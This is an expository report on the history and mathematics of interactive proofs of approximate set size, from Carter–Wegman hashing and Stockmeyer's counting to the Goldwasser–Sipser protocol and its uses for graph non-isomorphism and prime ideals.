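# Proving that a set is large or small: interactive protocols for approximate counting

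## Estimating the size of a set by hashing, 1979 to 1985

An interactive protocol for approximate counting lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a very large set has at least, or at most, a certain number of members. The prover has unlimited computing time and may lie. The verifier has little computing time but can toss coins. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, developed these protocols in the 1980s as tools for classifying problems. They had short protocols for "at least" by 1985, and the one that courses now usually teach dates from 1986. Their protocol for "at most" dates from 1987 and works only if the verifier holds a random member of the set and the prover does not know which one. Both kinds grew out of hashing, a technique for storing data, and most of the hashing ideas were in place by 1985.

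### Sets too big to list and too rare to hit

Let $S$ be a set of $n$-bit strings. No list of its members is available, but the verifier can quickly test whether a given string belongs to $S$, sometimes with the help of a short extra string called a witness. Lipton's *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009) uses the standard example of a logic circuit with $n$ inputs, where $S$ consists of the inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. Checking one input means running the circuit once. Counting all such inputs exactly is complete for #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of counting problems that Leslie Valiant defined in 1979, so a fast method for this count would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

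Checking every string is infeasible. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

A verifier can estimate the size of $S$ by random sampling if the density of $S$, the share of all possible strings that belong to it, is high enough. If a tenth of all strings belong to $S$, a thousand random strings will contain about a hundred members, which gives the verifier a decent estimate. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *Lecture 15*, point out that sampling fails once $S$ is much smaller than the space around it, because random guesses stop hitting it. Suppose $S$ has $2^{50}$ members, about a quadrillion, among the strings of 100 bits. Its density is then $2^{-50}$, and a billion random strings will almost surely contain no member. The same is true if $S$ has $2^{60}$ members or none, so a billion samples are too few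 to tell these sizes apart.

### What it means to prove a size

László Babai introduced one of the two standard models of such proofs in 1985, with King Arthur as the verifier and Merlin as the prover, and Babai and Moran (1988) described it in full. A protocol's completeness is how likely the verifier is to accept an honest prover of a true claim, and its soundness is how unlikely the verifier is to accept any prover of a false claim. Babai and Moran require the probability of acceptance to be above 2/3 in the first case and below 1/3 in the second. The exact figures hardly matter, because repeating the game reduces the error. If the two parties play $k$ times and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict falls below $0.943^k$, which is less than one in ten billion after 400 repetitions.

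Claims about size also need some slack. A protocol with a gap of 2 for the claim "at least two million members" must usually accept when the set has two million or more and usually reject when it has one million or fewer. If the set has a million and a half, the protocol may either accept or reject.

The verifier's coins can be public or private. The prover sees public coins as they are tossed, as when the verifier draws a random string and sends it over, but doesn't see private ones. Hiding the coins can be useful, for example when the prover claims that two networks have different shapes. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a test for this claim in which the verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its nodes, and asks the prover which one it was. If the shapes are the same, the prover can only guess.

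This report refers often to three classes of claims. NP contains claims that something exists and that have short, checkable proofs, such as "this circuit outputs 1 on some input", where the input itself is the proof. coNP contains claims that no such thing exists, such as "this circuit never outputs 1", and nobody knows how to give short proofs of these in general. AM, for Arthur and Merlin, contains claims that a prover can establish by exchanging a constant number of messages with a verifier whose coins are public. One example is "these two networks have different shapes", which has a public-coin protocol as well as the private-coin one above. Babai showed that any constant number of messages can be reduced to two, a random string from the verifier and a reply from the prover.

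### Carter and Wegman's random functions

In *Universal classes of hash functions* (1979), Larry Carter and Mark Wegman sought a fast way to store and retrieve records. A hash function maps a record's key to a slot in a table. For any fixed hash function, some collection of keys will pile up in a few slots. Carter and Wegman let the program pick its function at random from a suitable class, so the expected time to store and look up a sequence of keys grows only in proportion to its length, whatever the keys are.

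They gave three such classes. One of them, H3, is multiplication by a matrix of bits, as Araujo and Neves (2020), in *The circulant hash revisited*, describe it. To hash $n$-bit strings down to $b$ bits, fill a table $F$ of $b$ rows and $n$ columns with coin tosses and set

$$h(x) = Fx \bmod 2.$$

Each output bit comes from one row. The bit is 0 if the number of positions where both the row and the string $x$ have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, with the rows 1011 and 0110, the string 1101 shares two 1s with the first row and one with the second, so its hash is 01.

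Two different strings $u$ and $v$ get the same hash exactly when $Fz = 0$, where $z$ is the string that has a 1 wherever $u$ and $v$ differ. Since they differ in some position $j$, flipping the coin in position $j$ of a row flips that row's output on $z$, so the output is a fair coin toss. The $b$ rows are independent, so the probability that they all output 0 is $2^{-b}$. Babai and Moran rely on the same calculation.

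We also draw a target value $y$ of $b$ bits at random. Any single string hashes to $y$ with probability $2^{-b}$. (With a fixed target, this would fail for the all-zero string, which always hashes to zero.) Two different strings $u$ and $v$ both hash to $y$ if they collide and their shared value is $y$. This has probability $2^{-b} \cdot 2^{-b}$, the same as if $u$ and $v$ hashed to $y$ independently. Adding $y$ to the output to get $Fx + y$ therefore gives a pairwise independent hash function, which is a random function that maps any two different inputs to independent, uniformly random values.

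This property covers only pairs. Luby and Wigderson (2005), in *Pairwise Independence and Derandomization*, give a small example of how it differs from full independence. Two bits come from coin tosses, and a third is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. Requiring only the weaker property means the function can be specified with far fewer coin tosses. A completely random function from $n$ bits to $b$ bits takes $b \cdot 2^n$ tosses, far too many for the verifier to send, while the matrix takes $bn$. Luby and Wigderson also describe a family that needs only $2n$, which computes $ax + c$ in a number system with $2^n$ elements and keeps the first $b$ bits of the result.

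### How many members land on one value

Let $N$ be the number of members of $S$ that land on $y$. Each member lands there with probability $2^{-b}$, so the expected number is

$$\mu = \frac{|S|}{2^b}.$$

An average alone would not help much, since $N$ could be zero nearly always and enormous once in a while. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, rules this out. Write $N$ as a sum of terms, one for each member, where a term is 1 if the member lands on $y$ and 0 otherwise. A single term has variance $2^{-b}(1 - 2^{-b})$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a contribution from every pair of terms, and for independent pairs this contribution is zero. So

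$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = |S| \cdot 2^{-b}(1 - 2^{-b}) \le \mu.$$

This is the only step that uses independence, and it uses it only for pairs. That is why such a cheap function suffices.

Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into a probability. It says that a random quantity lies at distance $t$ or more from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by $t^2$. With $t = \varepsilon\mu$ this becomes

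$$\Pr\big[\,|N - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\mu\,\big] \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \mu}.$$

The larger the expected number $\mu$ of members that land on $y$, the closer the actual number is likely to be to $\mu$, in proportion. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ shows that the chance that nothing lands on $y$ is at most $1/\mu$, which is small when $\mu$ is large. When $\mu$ is small, Chebyshev isn't needed, because the chance that anything lands on $y$ is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is $\mu$.

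With $b = 20$, there are $2^{20}$ possible hash values, about a million. In a set of $2^{26}$ members, about 67 million, an average of 64 members hash to $y$, and the probability that none do is at most 1/64. In a set of $2^{14}$ members, about 16,000, the average is 1/64, so the probability that any member hashes to $y$ is at most 1/64. Checking whether any member hashes to $y$ therefore distinguishes the large set from the small one with an error probability under 2 percent. For a set of about a million members, the average is 1, and the test gives little information.

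The result does not depend on the length $n$ of the strings, so hashing works even for sparse sets, where sampling fails. By varying $b$, one can find the order of magnitude of any set's size.

However, this requires finding the members that hash to $y$, which is no easier for a verifier that can only check membership than finding any other rare string.

### Collisions as evidence, 1983

In 1983, Michael Sipser and Péter Gács used hashing to estimate set sizes while studying fast randomized algorithms that sometimes give the wrong answer. They wanted to show that any problem solved by such an algorithm can also be solved by one that errs in only one direction, provided the new algorithm can get answers to NP questions. To do this, they had to measure the set of coin sequences on which the original algorithm accepts. This set contains nearly all the sequences if the right answer is yes and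 a small fraction of them if it is no, so showing that the set is large shows that the answer is yes.

Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues retell the argument as a two-message protocol in *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments*. The verifier sends some random hash functions, and the prover replies with two different members of $S$ that have the same hash under one of them. If $S$ has more members than there are hash values, such a pair must exist, by the pigeonhole principle. If $S$ is small enough, there is probably no such pair for the prover to find, even with unlimited computing power.

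A set must be much smaller than $2^b$ to be likely to avoid a collision under a single hash function, because the expected number of colliding pairs is about $|S|^2/2^{b+1}$. With $b = 20$, any set of more than 1,048,576 members is sure to have a collision. A set of 100 members has one with probability below half a percent, but at 1,000 members the expected number of colliding pairs is close to one half. Testing for a single collision therefore distinguishes sets of over a million members from sets of a few hundred, which is a very wide gap.

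The gap between the set sizes that the protocol can distinguish narrows a lot if the prover must do more. The verifier sends $m$ independent hash functions, and the prover names one member of $S$ and, for each function, another member that collides with it. Suppose $b = 20$ and $m = 30$. Each function leaves at most $2^{20}$ members without a partner, so at most $30 \cdot 2^{20}$ members lack a partner under at least one function. A set with more than 31.5 million members therefore always contains a member with a partner under all 30. If the set has at most $2^{19}$ members, about half a million, a given member has a partner under one function with probability below 1/2, and under all 30 with probability below $2^{-30}$. The probability that any of the $2^{19}$ members has a partner under all 30 is therefore less than 1 in 2,000. This reduces the gap from a factor of thousands to a factor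 of 60, and an honest prover with a large enough set never fails. A factor of 60 is small enough for Sipser and Gács's problem, because repeating the original algorithm makes its error, and with it the smaller of the two possible sets, as small a fraction as one likes.

### Stockmeyer's counting with an oracle, 1983

Larry Stockmeyer presented a paper on approximate counting at the same conference in 1983. Sipser and Gács had needed only to tell two sizes apart. Stockmeyer, who built on Sipser's ideas, wanted an estimate of the size of any set with a fast membership check. The theorem, as Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, states it, is that for every counting problem in #P with true answer $f$ on an input of length $n$, and for every polynomial $p$, a polynomial-time algorithm with a suitable oracle finds a number $g$ with

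$$f \le g \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{p(n)}\right) f.$$

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers every question of a certain type correctly in one step. An algorithm without randomness needs an oracle for questions one level above NP, of the form "is there a $y$ such that every $z$ has this property?" If the algorithm may use randomness and fail with a small probability, an oracle for NP is enough.

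*Notes for Lecture 6* (Trevisan 2008) gives a version of the randomized algorithm with all its constants, taken from lecture notes by Oded Goldreich. The set $S$ consists of the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which are the ways of setting its variables to true or false that make the formula true. The core of the algorithm is a comparison that, given a number $k$, should output yes if $S$ has at least $2^{k+1}$ members and no if $S$ has fewer than $2^k$. For $k$ up to 5, the oracle can settle this exactly. For larger $k$, the algorithm draws a pairwise independent hash function with $k - 5$ output bits and asks the oracle whether at least 48 members of $S$ hash to zero.

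The constants come from Chebyshev's inequality. If $|S| = 2^{k+1}$, the expected number of members at zero is 64 and the variance is at most 64. A count of 48 or below misses the mean by at least 16, which has probability at most $64/16^2 = 1/4$, and a larger set makes this less likely. If $|S| < 2^k$, the expected number is below 32, and reaching 48 has probability at most $32/16^2 = 1/8$. Repeating each comparison about $\log n$ times and taking the majority makes it likely that all the comparisons are right. The algorithm tries $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ until the first no, and outputs $2^k$. For a formula with $2^{50}$ satisfying assignments, it should return yes up to $k = 49$ and no at $k = 51$, and either answer is possible at $k = 50$. The output is therefore $2^{50}$ or $2^{51}$, both within a factor of 2 of the true count.

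A trick that Lipton calls an amplifier can sharpen an estimate that is only accurate within a factor of 2. If a formula has $t$ satisfying assignments, then joining $r$ copies of it with "and", each with its own variables, gives a formula with $t^r$. Estimating $t^r$ within a factor of 2 and taking the $r$-th root gives an estimate of $t$ within a factor of $2^{1/r}$. With 70 copies, the error is below 1 percent.

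Trying every $k$ takes about $n$ comparisons, while binary search takes about $\log n$. Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Approximate Model Counting* that Stockmeyer showed that on the order of $\log n$ calls to an NP oracle are necessary and sufficient.

Some oracle of this strength is necessary unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently. Any estimate within a constant factor distinguishes zero from one, so it reveals whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. Exact counting appears much harder than approximate counting, which needs only an NP oracle and randomness. Some years after Stockmeyer's paper, Seinosuke Toda proved that an oracle for exact counts would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP and adds further layers of "there is" and "for every". Fortnow notes that if exact counting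 were possible with the tools of any fixed level of this hierarchy, the levels above it would all collapse into one.

An algorithm with the NP oracle can also draw random members of $S$. In the method Trevisan describes, it estimates how many satisfying assignments have the first variable true and how many have it false, chooses the variable's value at random in that proportion, and moves on to the next variable. If the estimates are accurate enough, it draws every member with nearly the same probability. A verifier without an oracle needs another source for a random member of a sparse set.

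### Babai's approximate lower bounds, 1985

Babai replaced the oracle with Merlin, whom Arthur has no reason to trust. Babai's 1985 paper introduced Arthur–Merlin games and, as far as Chaidos and colleagues know, was the first to use the term "approximate lower bound" in connection with proof systems. Babai was interested in groups of matrices, and the bounds helped show that claims about these groups, including claims about their size, belong to AM.

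Babai and Moran later wrote out the definition and a protocol. Fix a small $\varepsilon$. Merlin claims that $S$ has more than $N$ members. He should win with probability above 2/3 if it has at least $(1+\varepsilon)N$, and with probability below 1/3 if it has at most $N$. In their protocol, Merlin rather than Arthur chooses the hash function. He sends a matrix $C$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is large enough that few members of $S$ collide, and claims that the set of hash values $C(S)$ is almost as big as $S$. $k$ is also small enough that $C(S)$ is dense among the $k$-bit strings, so Arthur can estimate its size by sampling. Arthur sends random $k$-bit strings, and Merlin answers as many as he can, each with a member of $S$ that hashes to that string.

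Letting Merlin pick the matrix $C$ is safe because a function cannot have more outputs than inputs, so $C(S)$ is never larger than $S$. An honest Merlin can find a good matrix because, under a random matrix, most members of $S$ do not collide with any other member.

For $N$ = 1,000,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Babai and Moran's rule gives $k = 24$, so there are 16.8 million possible hash values. If the set has 1.3 million members, an honest Merlin can find a matrix that maps them to at least 1.17 million different values. When Arthur sends 10,000 random strings, this Merlin can answer about 697 of them on average, while a Merlin whose set has only a million members can answer at most about 596. If Arthur accepts when he gets at least 647 answers, Chebyshev's inequality puts the probability of a wrong verdict below 1/3 in both cases. The two sizes differ by a factor of only 1.3, but Arthur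 has to send thousands of strings to tell them apart. The hashing protocol that Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser published in 1986 is also of this kind.

The results so far are lower bounds, but Babai and Moran also obtain one upper bound indirectly, on the number of symmetries of a network. A symmetry is a relabelling of the network's nodes that leaves the pattern of links unchanged. A network with $n$ nodes and $a$ symmetries has exactly $n!/a$ different relabelled copies, where $n!$ is the number of ways to order $n$ things. Three nodes in a row have two symmetries and three copies, while a triangle has six symmetries and only one copy. To show that a network has few symmetries, Merlin therefore proves a lower bound on the number of copies. This method requires an exact formula linking the size of the set to the size of another set that grows as the first one shrinks, and a set that comes with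 only a membership check has no such formula.

Stockmeyer's algorithm can determine directly whether $S$ is large or small, because its oracle is always right. If the oracle answers that 48 members of $S$ hash to zero, the algorithm concludes that $S$ is large. If it answers that there are fewer than 48, the algorithm concludes that $S$ is small. When a prover replaces the oracle, the verifier can confirm only a yes. The prover can support a yes by listing the 48 members, which the verifier checks one by one. If he says no and lists 30 members as the only ones that hash to zero, the verifier can check those 30 but can't tell whether he has left out a thousand more.

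## Proving that a set is large, 1986

In the lower-bound protocol, the verifier announces a random condition, and the prover has to produce a member of the set that meets it, which the verifier can confirm. A large set probably contains such a member, which the prover can find by searching, but a small set probably doesn't. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) used this protocol in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* to prove the broader result that provers can't establish more claims when the verifier hides its coin tosses.

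### One challenge and one reply

Let $S$ be a set of $n$-bit strings with a fast membership check, and suppose the prover claims that $S$ has far more than $2^b$ members. Aiello and Hastad, in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds*, write the protocol in three steps:

1. The verifier draws a random hash function $h$ with $b$ output bits and a random target $z$ of $b$ bits, and sends both to the prover.
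2. The prover replies with a string $x$.
3. The verifier accepts if $x$ belongs to $S$ and $h(x) = z$.

The hash function is Carter and Wegman's random table of bits. For strings of 100 bits and $b = 50$, the verifier tosses 5,050 coins, hashes one string and runs one membership check. The prover may have to search the whole set, but he has unlimited time.

Nothing the prover does matters except his choice of $x$, so his best strategy is to look for a member that hashes to $z$ and send it if there is one. When he plays this way,

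$$1 - \frac{2^b}{|S|} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}] \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{2^b}.$$

Both bounds follow from the hashing calculation, where $\mu = |S|/2^b$ is the expected number of members of $S$ that hash to $z$. The upper bound, which gives soundness, is the sum of each member's probability of hashing to $z$. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can't exceed it, because when no member hashes to $z$, he has none to send.

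Completeness follows from the lower bound. The variance is also at most $\mu$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that no member hashes to $z$ is at most $\mu/\mu^2 = 2^b/|S|$.

The upper bound holds for any hash function, for the same reason that Babai and Moran could let Merlin pick theirs. A bad hash function, one that maps most of the members to a few values, therefore can't help a cheating prover, though it can make an honest one more likely to fail.

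### Widening a gap of two

The bounds are useless if $|S|$ is close to $2^b$. Suppose the prover claims that a set has $2^{20}$ members, about a million, and the verifier has to reject if the set has only $2^{19}$. With $b = 19$, the bounds guarantee that the verifier accepts the large set with probability at least 1/2, but they don't rule out that it always accepts the small one. With $b = 20$, the verifier accepts the small set with probability at most 1/2, but the bounds don't guarantee that it ever accepts the large one.

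The remedy is to use the amplifier trick again, with lists of members in place of copies of a formula. The tenth Cartesian power of $S$, written $S^{10}$, is the set of all ordered lists of ten members of $S$, with repeats allowed. The verifier can quickly check membership in $S^{10}$ by checking each of the ten entries. Since $S^{10}$ has $|S|^{10}$ members, the two possible sizes are now $2^{200}$ and $2^{190}$. With $b = 195$, an honest prover fails with probability at most $2^{195}/2^{200} = 1/32$, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $2^{190}/2^{195} = 1/32$. Using lists of 40 members and $b = 780$ reduces both bounds to about one in a million.

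Lists of length $k$ turn a gap of $g$ into a gap of $g^k$. If $2^b$ is midway between the two possible numbers of lists on a logarithmic scale, each error is about $g^{-k/2}$. To get both errors below 1/3 for a gap of 1.3, between 1,000,000 members and 1,300,000, the protocol needs lists of nine members and $b = 181$. In Babai and Moran's protocol, Arthur sent 10,000 random strings for the same two sizes. For a gap of $1 + \varepsilon$, $k$ has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so very small gaps need long lists. Researchers have been shortening such proofs since 2023.

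Another way to handle a gap of two is to play the original game many times and count how often the prover succeeds. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) does this, using a second lower bound that is better when the expected number $\mu$ of matching members is below 1. The probability that at least one member hashes to $z$ is at least the sum of the individual probabilities minus the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that both members hash to $z$. This difference is at least $\mu - \mu^2/2$. With $b = 21$, a set of $2^{20}$ members has $\mu = 1/2$, so the prover succeeds with probability at least 3/8. If the set is larger, the prover can ignore the extra members. With a set of $2^{19}$ members, the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4.

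The verifier can send all the challenges at once, because each has its own hash function and target and the prover's chance of meeting one does not depend on the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent trials, 444 challenges are enough to bring both errors below 1/32 if the verifier accepts when the prover meets at least 139. The list version achieves about the same with one challenge and ten members.

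### When membership needs a witness

If the verifier cannot recognise members of $S$ unaided, the prover sends a witness $w$ along with $x$, and the verifier uses it to check that $x$ belongs to $S$. Aiello and Hastad note that this change is easy to make, and the proof barely changes. An element has a witness exactly when it belongs to $S$, so the prover can still get $x$ accepted only if $x$ is a member that hashes to $z$.

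The verifier must hash only $x$, not the witness $w$. Otherwise the protocol would measure the number of pairs $(x, w)$, and a small set whose members each have many witnesses would appear large.

The witness can itself be an interactive proof. Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *Advanced Complexity Theory, Lecture 15*, state the protocol for sets whose membership the prover can establish by a further public-coin proof. After sending $x$, the prover uses the agreed proof to convince the verifier that $x$ is in the set.

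The order of the messages also matters, because the prover must not be able to change $S$ after seeing the challenge. Suppose the prover chooses a 30-bit parameter $a$ in the rule for $S$, and the set has only 1,000 members whatever $a$ is. If he has to name $a$ before the verifier sends a challenge with $b = 20$, he succeeds with probability below one in a thousand. If he may name $a$ after seeing $h$ and $z$, he has $2^{30}$ sets to choose from. Together they can contain about a trillion strings, of which about a million hash to the target. He wins by picking one of these strings and announcing a value of $a$ whose set contains it.

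The verifier can send its challenge before the prover chooses $a$, provided the error is small enough. If the lists are long enough to push the error for each fixed $a$ below $2^{-32}$, a prover who chooses among $2^{30}$ values of $a$ after seeing the challenge still succeeds with probability at most 1/4. Babai reduces any constant number of messages to two in a similar way, by making the error small enough that the verifier's message can be moved to the front.

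### Two different graphs

A graph is a network, a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one can turn it into the other. Showing such a relabelling proves that they are isomorphic, but proving that they are not would mean ruling out all $n!$ relabellings of $n$ nodes, and no one had a short proof in general.

In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson run their private-coin shuffling test many times at once. The common input is a pair of graphs, $G_0$ and $G_1$.

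1. The verifier secretly tosses $m$ coins. For each coin it takes $G_0$ or $G_1$, depending on how the coin fell, relabels the nodes at random, and sends the resulting graph to the prover.
2. The prover says, for each of the $m$ graphs, whether it came from $G_0$ or from $G_1$.
3. The verifier accepts if all $m$ answers are right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, each shuffled graph is a copy of only one of them, and the prover can tell which. If they are isomorphic, he can only guess, because a random relabelling of $G_0$ is as likely to produce any given graph as a random relabelling of $G_1$. He guesses correctly for all $m$ graphs with probability $2^{-m}$. With 20 graphs, a false claim is accepted about once in a million attempts.

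The lower-bound protocol gives a proof with public coins, although secrecy looks essential because a prover who saw the coins could repeat them. The protocol uses the set of all graphs that are isomorphic to $G_0$ or to $G_1$. If neither graph has any symmetry, each has $n!$ relabelled copies. The set then has $2 \cdot n!$ members if the two graphs are not isomorphic and $n!$ if they are, because isomorphic graphs have the same copies.

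This count is wrong for symmetric graphs, because they have fewer distinct copies. A triangle has one copy and a path of three nodes has three, so the set has only $1 + 3 = 4$ members. That is fewer than the $3! = 6$ expected without symmetries for isomorphic graphs, and the 12 expected for non-isomorphic ones.

The fix is to count pairs $(H, \sigma)$, where $H$ is a graph isomorphic to $G_0$ or $G_1$ and $\sigma$ is an automorphism, or symmetry, of $H$. A graph with $a$ automorphisms has $n!/a$ copies, and each copy has $a$ automorphisms of its own, so every graph contributes exactly

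$$\frac{n!}{a} \cdot a = n!$$

pairs. The triangle contributes one copy with six automorphisms and the path three copies with two each, which makes $6 + 6 = 12$ pairs. For two paths there are only the 6. The identity, which moves no node, must count as an automorphism here. UIC's notes leave it out, but then a graph with no other symmetry would contribute no pairs at all.

The prover can now show that the set of pairs has $2 \cdot n!$ members rather than $n!$. He sends a pair that meets the challenge, together with a witness consisting of a bit that identifies $G_0$ or $G_1$ and a relabelling that turns that graph into $H$. The verifier checks the relabelling, checks that $\sigma$ leaves $H$ unchanged, and hashes only the pair. If it also hashed the bit, every pair would count twice when the graphs are isomorphic, and the set would have $2 \cdot n!$ members in both cases.

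For graphs with 10 nodes, the possible sizes are 7,257,600 and 3,628,800. With lists of ten pairs and $b = 223$, an honest prover fails with probability about 1 in 30, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability about 1 in 34. The proof takes two messages and the verifier has no secrets, so graph non-isomorphism is in AM. Babai and Moran also proved this directly and extended the proof to a problem about permutation groups.

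Goldreich and colleagues concluded that if deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic were NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, then every claim in coNP would have a short interactive proof. The polynomial-time hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists don't expect such a collapse, so they think graph isomorphism is probably easier than the hardest problems in NP.

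### One curve or two

The same factor of two appears in algebra. Garg, Oliveira and Saxena (2025) use the lower-bound protocol in *Primes via Zeros* to show that an ideal is not prime. The ideal generated by a list of polynomials contains every polynomial obtained by multiplying those on the list by arbitrary polynomials and adding the results. It is prime if, whenever it contains a product $fg$, it contains $f$ or $g$. In the main case, the question is whether the common zeros of the polynomials form a single curve or several. The ideal generated by $x^2 - y^2$ is not prime, because $x^2 - y^2 = (x-y)(x+y)$ and neither factor belongs to it. Its zeros form two crossing lines.

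Over the complex numbers, a single curve and a pair of curves both have infinitely many points, so counting points can't distinguish them. Garg and colleagues therefore work modulo a prime $p$, where each coordinate is one of $0, 1, \ldots, p-1$ and the verifier can check a point by substituting it into the equations. A theorem of Serge Lang and André Weil implies that a single curve has about $p$ points and a pair has about $2p$, as long as each curve in the pair can be described by equations modulo $p$. For example, the parabola $y = x^2$ has exactly $p$ points, and the two lines have $2p - 1$.

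The prover can't use just any prime. The polynomial $x^2 - 2y^2$ also describes two lines, $x = \sqrt{2}\,y$ and $x = -\sqrt{2}\,y$, but they exist modulo $p$ only if 2 has a square root modulo $p$. It has one modulo 7, since $3^2 = 9$ leaves remainder 2, and there are 13 points. It has none modulo 5, so the only point is $(0, 0)$. Other primes give too many points. The equation $x(x-1) = ay$ describes a single curve, but modulo a prime that divides $a$ it becomes $x(x-1) = 0$, which is two lines.

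So the prover and verifier run the lower-bound protocol twice. The first time, the set consists of the primes $p$, up to some bound, for which there are about $2p$ points modulo $p$. Enough primes have this property if there are two curves, but few do if there is only one. The prover answers the challenge with a prime $p$ that hashes to the target, and then has to show that $p$ belongs to the set. The primes are far too large for the verifier to count the points, so they run the protocol again on the set of points modulo $p$. The verifier must send the second challenge after the prover has named the prime.

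To guarantee enough suitable primes, Garg and colleagues assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis for number fields. Their protocol puts the claim "this ideal is not prime" in AM for two large classes of ideals, provided the verifier knows the dimension of the set of zeros. The best earlier methods needed exponential time or, for one of the classes, a polynomial amount of memory. Pascal Koiran had used the lower-bound protocol on a set of primes in 1996 to show that a system of polynomial equations has a solution.

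### Turning private coins into public ones

The public-coin proof for graphs relied on knowing how many different graphs the verifier could send. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that every private-coin interactive proof has a public-coin counterpart. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff had introduced the private-coin model in 1985, the same year Babai introduced the public-coin model, and it was not obvious that the two were equally powerful.

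In a protocol with one question and one answer, the verifier tosses $\ell$ coins to get a sequence $\rho$ and computes a question $\alpha$ from it. The prover answers with $\beta$, and the verifier accepts or rejects based on $\rho$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept on nearly all of the $2^\ell$ coin sequences, but if it is false, every prover fails on nearly all of them. In the public-coin version, the prover shows that the number of accepting sequences is large.

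The prover proves the size in two stages, because he has to commit to an answer that depends on the question alone, before any particular coin sequence is considered. He can't just run the lower-bound protocol once on the coin sequences for which some answer would be accepted. In the graph test, every sequence has such an answer, namely the one that repeats the coins.

Suppose, to begin with, that there are $N$ possible questions, that they are all equally likely, and that the honest prover always succeeds. Each question then comes from $2^\ell/N$ coin sequences. Arnon and Rothblum (2019), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, use this case to explain the conversion, which goes as follows:

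1. The prover states $N$.
2. The verifier sends a challenge for the set of possible questions. The prover replies with a question $\alpha$ that meets it and an answer $\beta$.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge for the set of coin sequences that lead to the question $\alpha$ and on which the original verifier accepts the answer $\beta$. The prover replies with a sequence $\rho$ that meets it.
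4. The verifier computes the question from $\rho$, checks that it is $\alpha$, and checks that the original verifier would accept.

Suppose there are 30 coins and $N = 2^{12}$ questions, so each question comes from $2^{18}$ coin sequences. Let the first challenge have 9 output bits and the second 15. An honest prover fails the first with probability at most $2^9/2^{12} = 1/8$ and the second with probability at most $2^{15}/2^{18} = 1/8$, so he succeeds with probability at least $3/4$.

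Now suppose the claim is false and the best cheating prover succeeds in the original protocol with probability $2^{-12}$. However he answers the questions, at most $2^{18}$ of the $2^{30}$ sequences lead to acceptance. He can use one of these sequences only if its question hits the first target, which has probability $2^{-9}$, and the sequence itself hits the second, which has probability $2^{-15}$. His total chance of success is therefore at most $2^{18} \cdot 2^{-24} = 1/64$.

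Claiming a false value of $N$ doesn't help the prover. If he claims $2^{20}$ questions instead of $2^{12}$, he is also claiming that each comes from only $2^{10}$ sequences, and the verifier uses 17 and 7 output bits instead of 9 and 15. The sum is still 24, so the bound is still 1/64.

In most protocols the questions are not equally likely. Goldwasser and Sipser handled this by sorting the questions into clusters, as Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) describe in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*. Within a cluster, the number of accepting coin sequences that produce each question varies by at most a factor of two, so with $\ell$ coins there are about $\ell$ clusters. The prover states the size of each cluster, the verifier checks that together the clusters account for enough accepting sequences, and they continue with the cluster that contains the most accepting sequences.

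The prover can still cheat somewhat, because the verifier never tests what he said about the other clusters. Even if all the accepting sequences belong to one cluster, he can claim almost as many in each of the rest, and so exaggerate the total by a factor of about $\ell$. The conversion therefore works only if the original protocol has a gap between true and false claims large enough to withstand this exaggeration. Repeating the original protocol first makes the gap large enough. For example, fifty parallel copies of a protocol with 100 coins and an error of 1/2 use 5,000 coins and have an error of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion, so an exaggeration by a factor of a few thousand hardly matters.

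When there are several rounds, the prover and the verifier treat each question in this way, always counting the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far, and the losses multiply. With $r$ rounds, the original method needs a gap of order $\ell^r$. Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduce this to $c^r$ for a constant $c$. In their version, the verifier picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to the number of accepting sequences the prover claims for it. A prover who exaggerates that number makes the verifier more likely to test the cluster. They also show that a constant loss per round is unavoidable with this method.

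A protocol with $Q$ rounds, each consisting of a question and an answer, becomes one with $Q + 2$ rounds. The prover uses one extra round to make his opening claim and the other to produce the coins at the end. Babai's reduction to two messages then places every claim with a private-coin proof that takes a constant number of rounds in AM.

Public-coin proofs are much easier to analyse. A prover who sees all the coins knows as much as the verifier, so his best chance of success is a formula that alternates between an average over the verifier's coins and a maximum over his own replies. Goldreich and Leshkowitz list three general theorems that researchers have proved only by way of the conversion. One allows interactive proofs to make do with half as many rounds. Another removes the risk that the verifier rejects an honest prover. The third, which assumes that one-way functions exist, turns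 every interactive proof into one from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert.)

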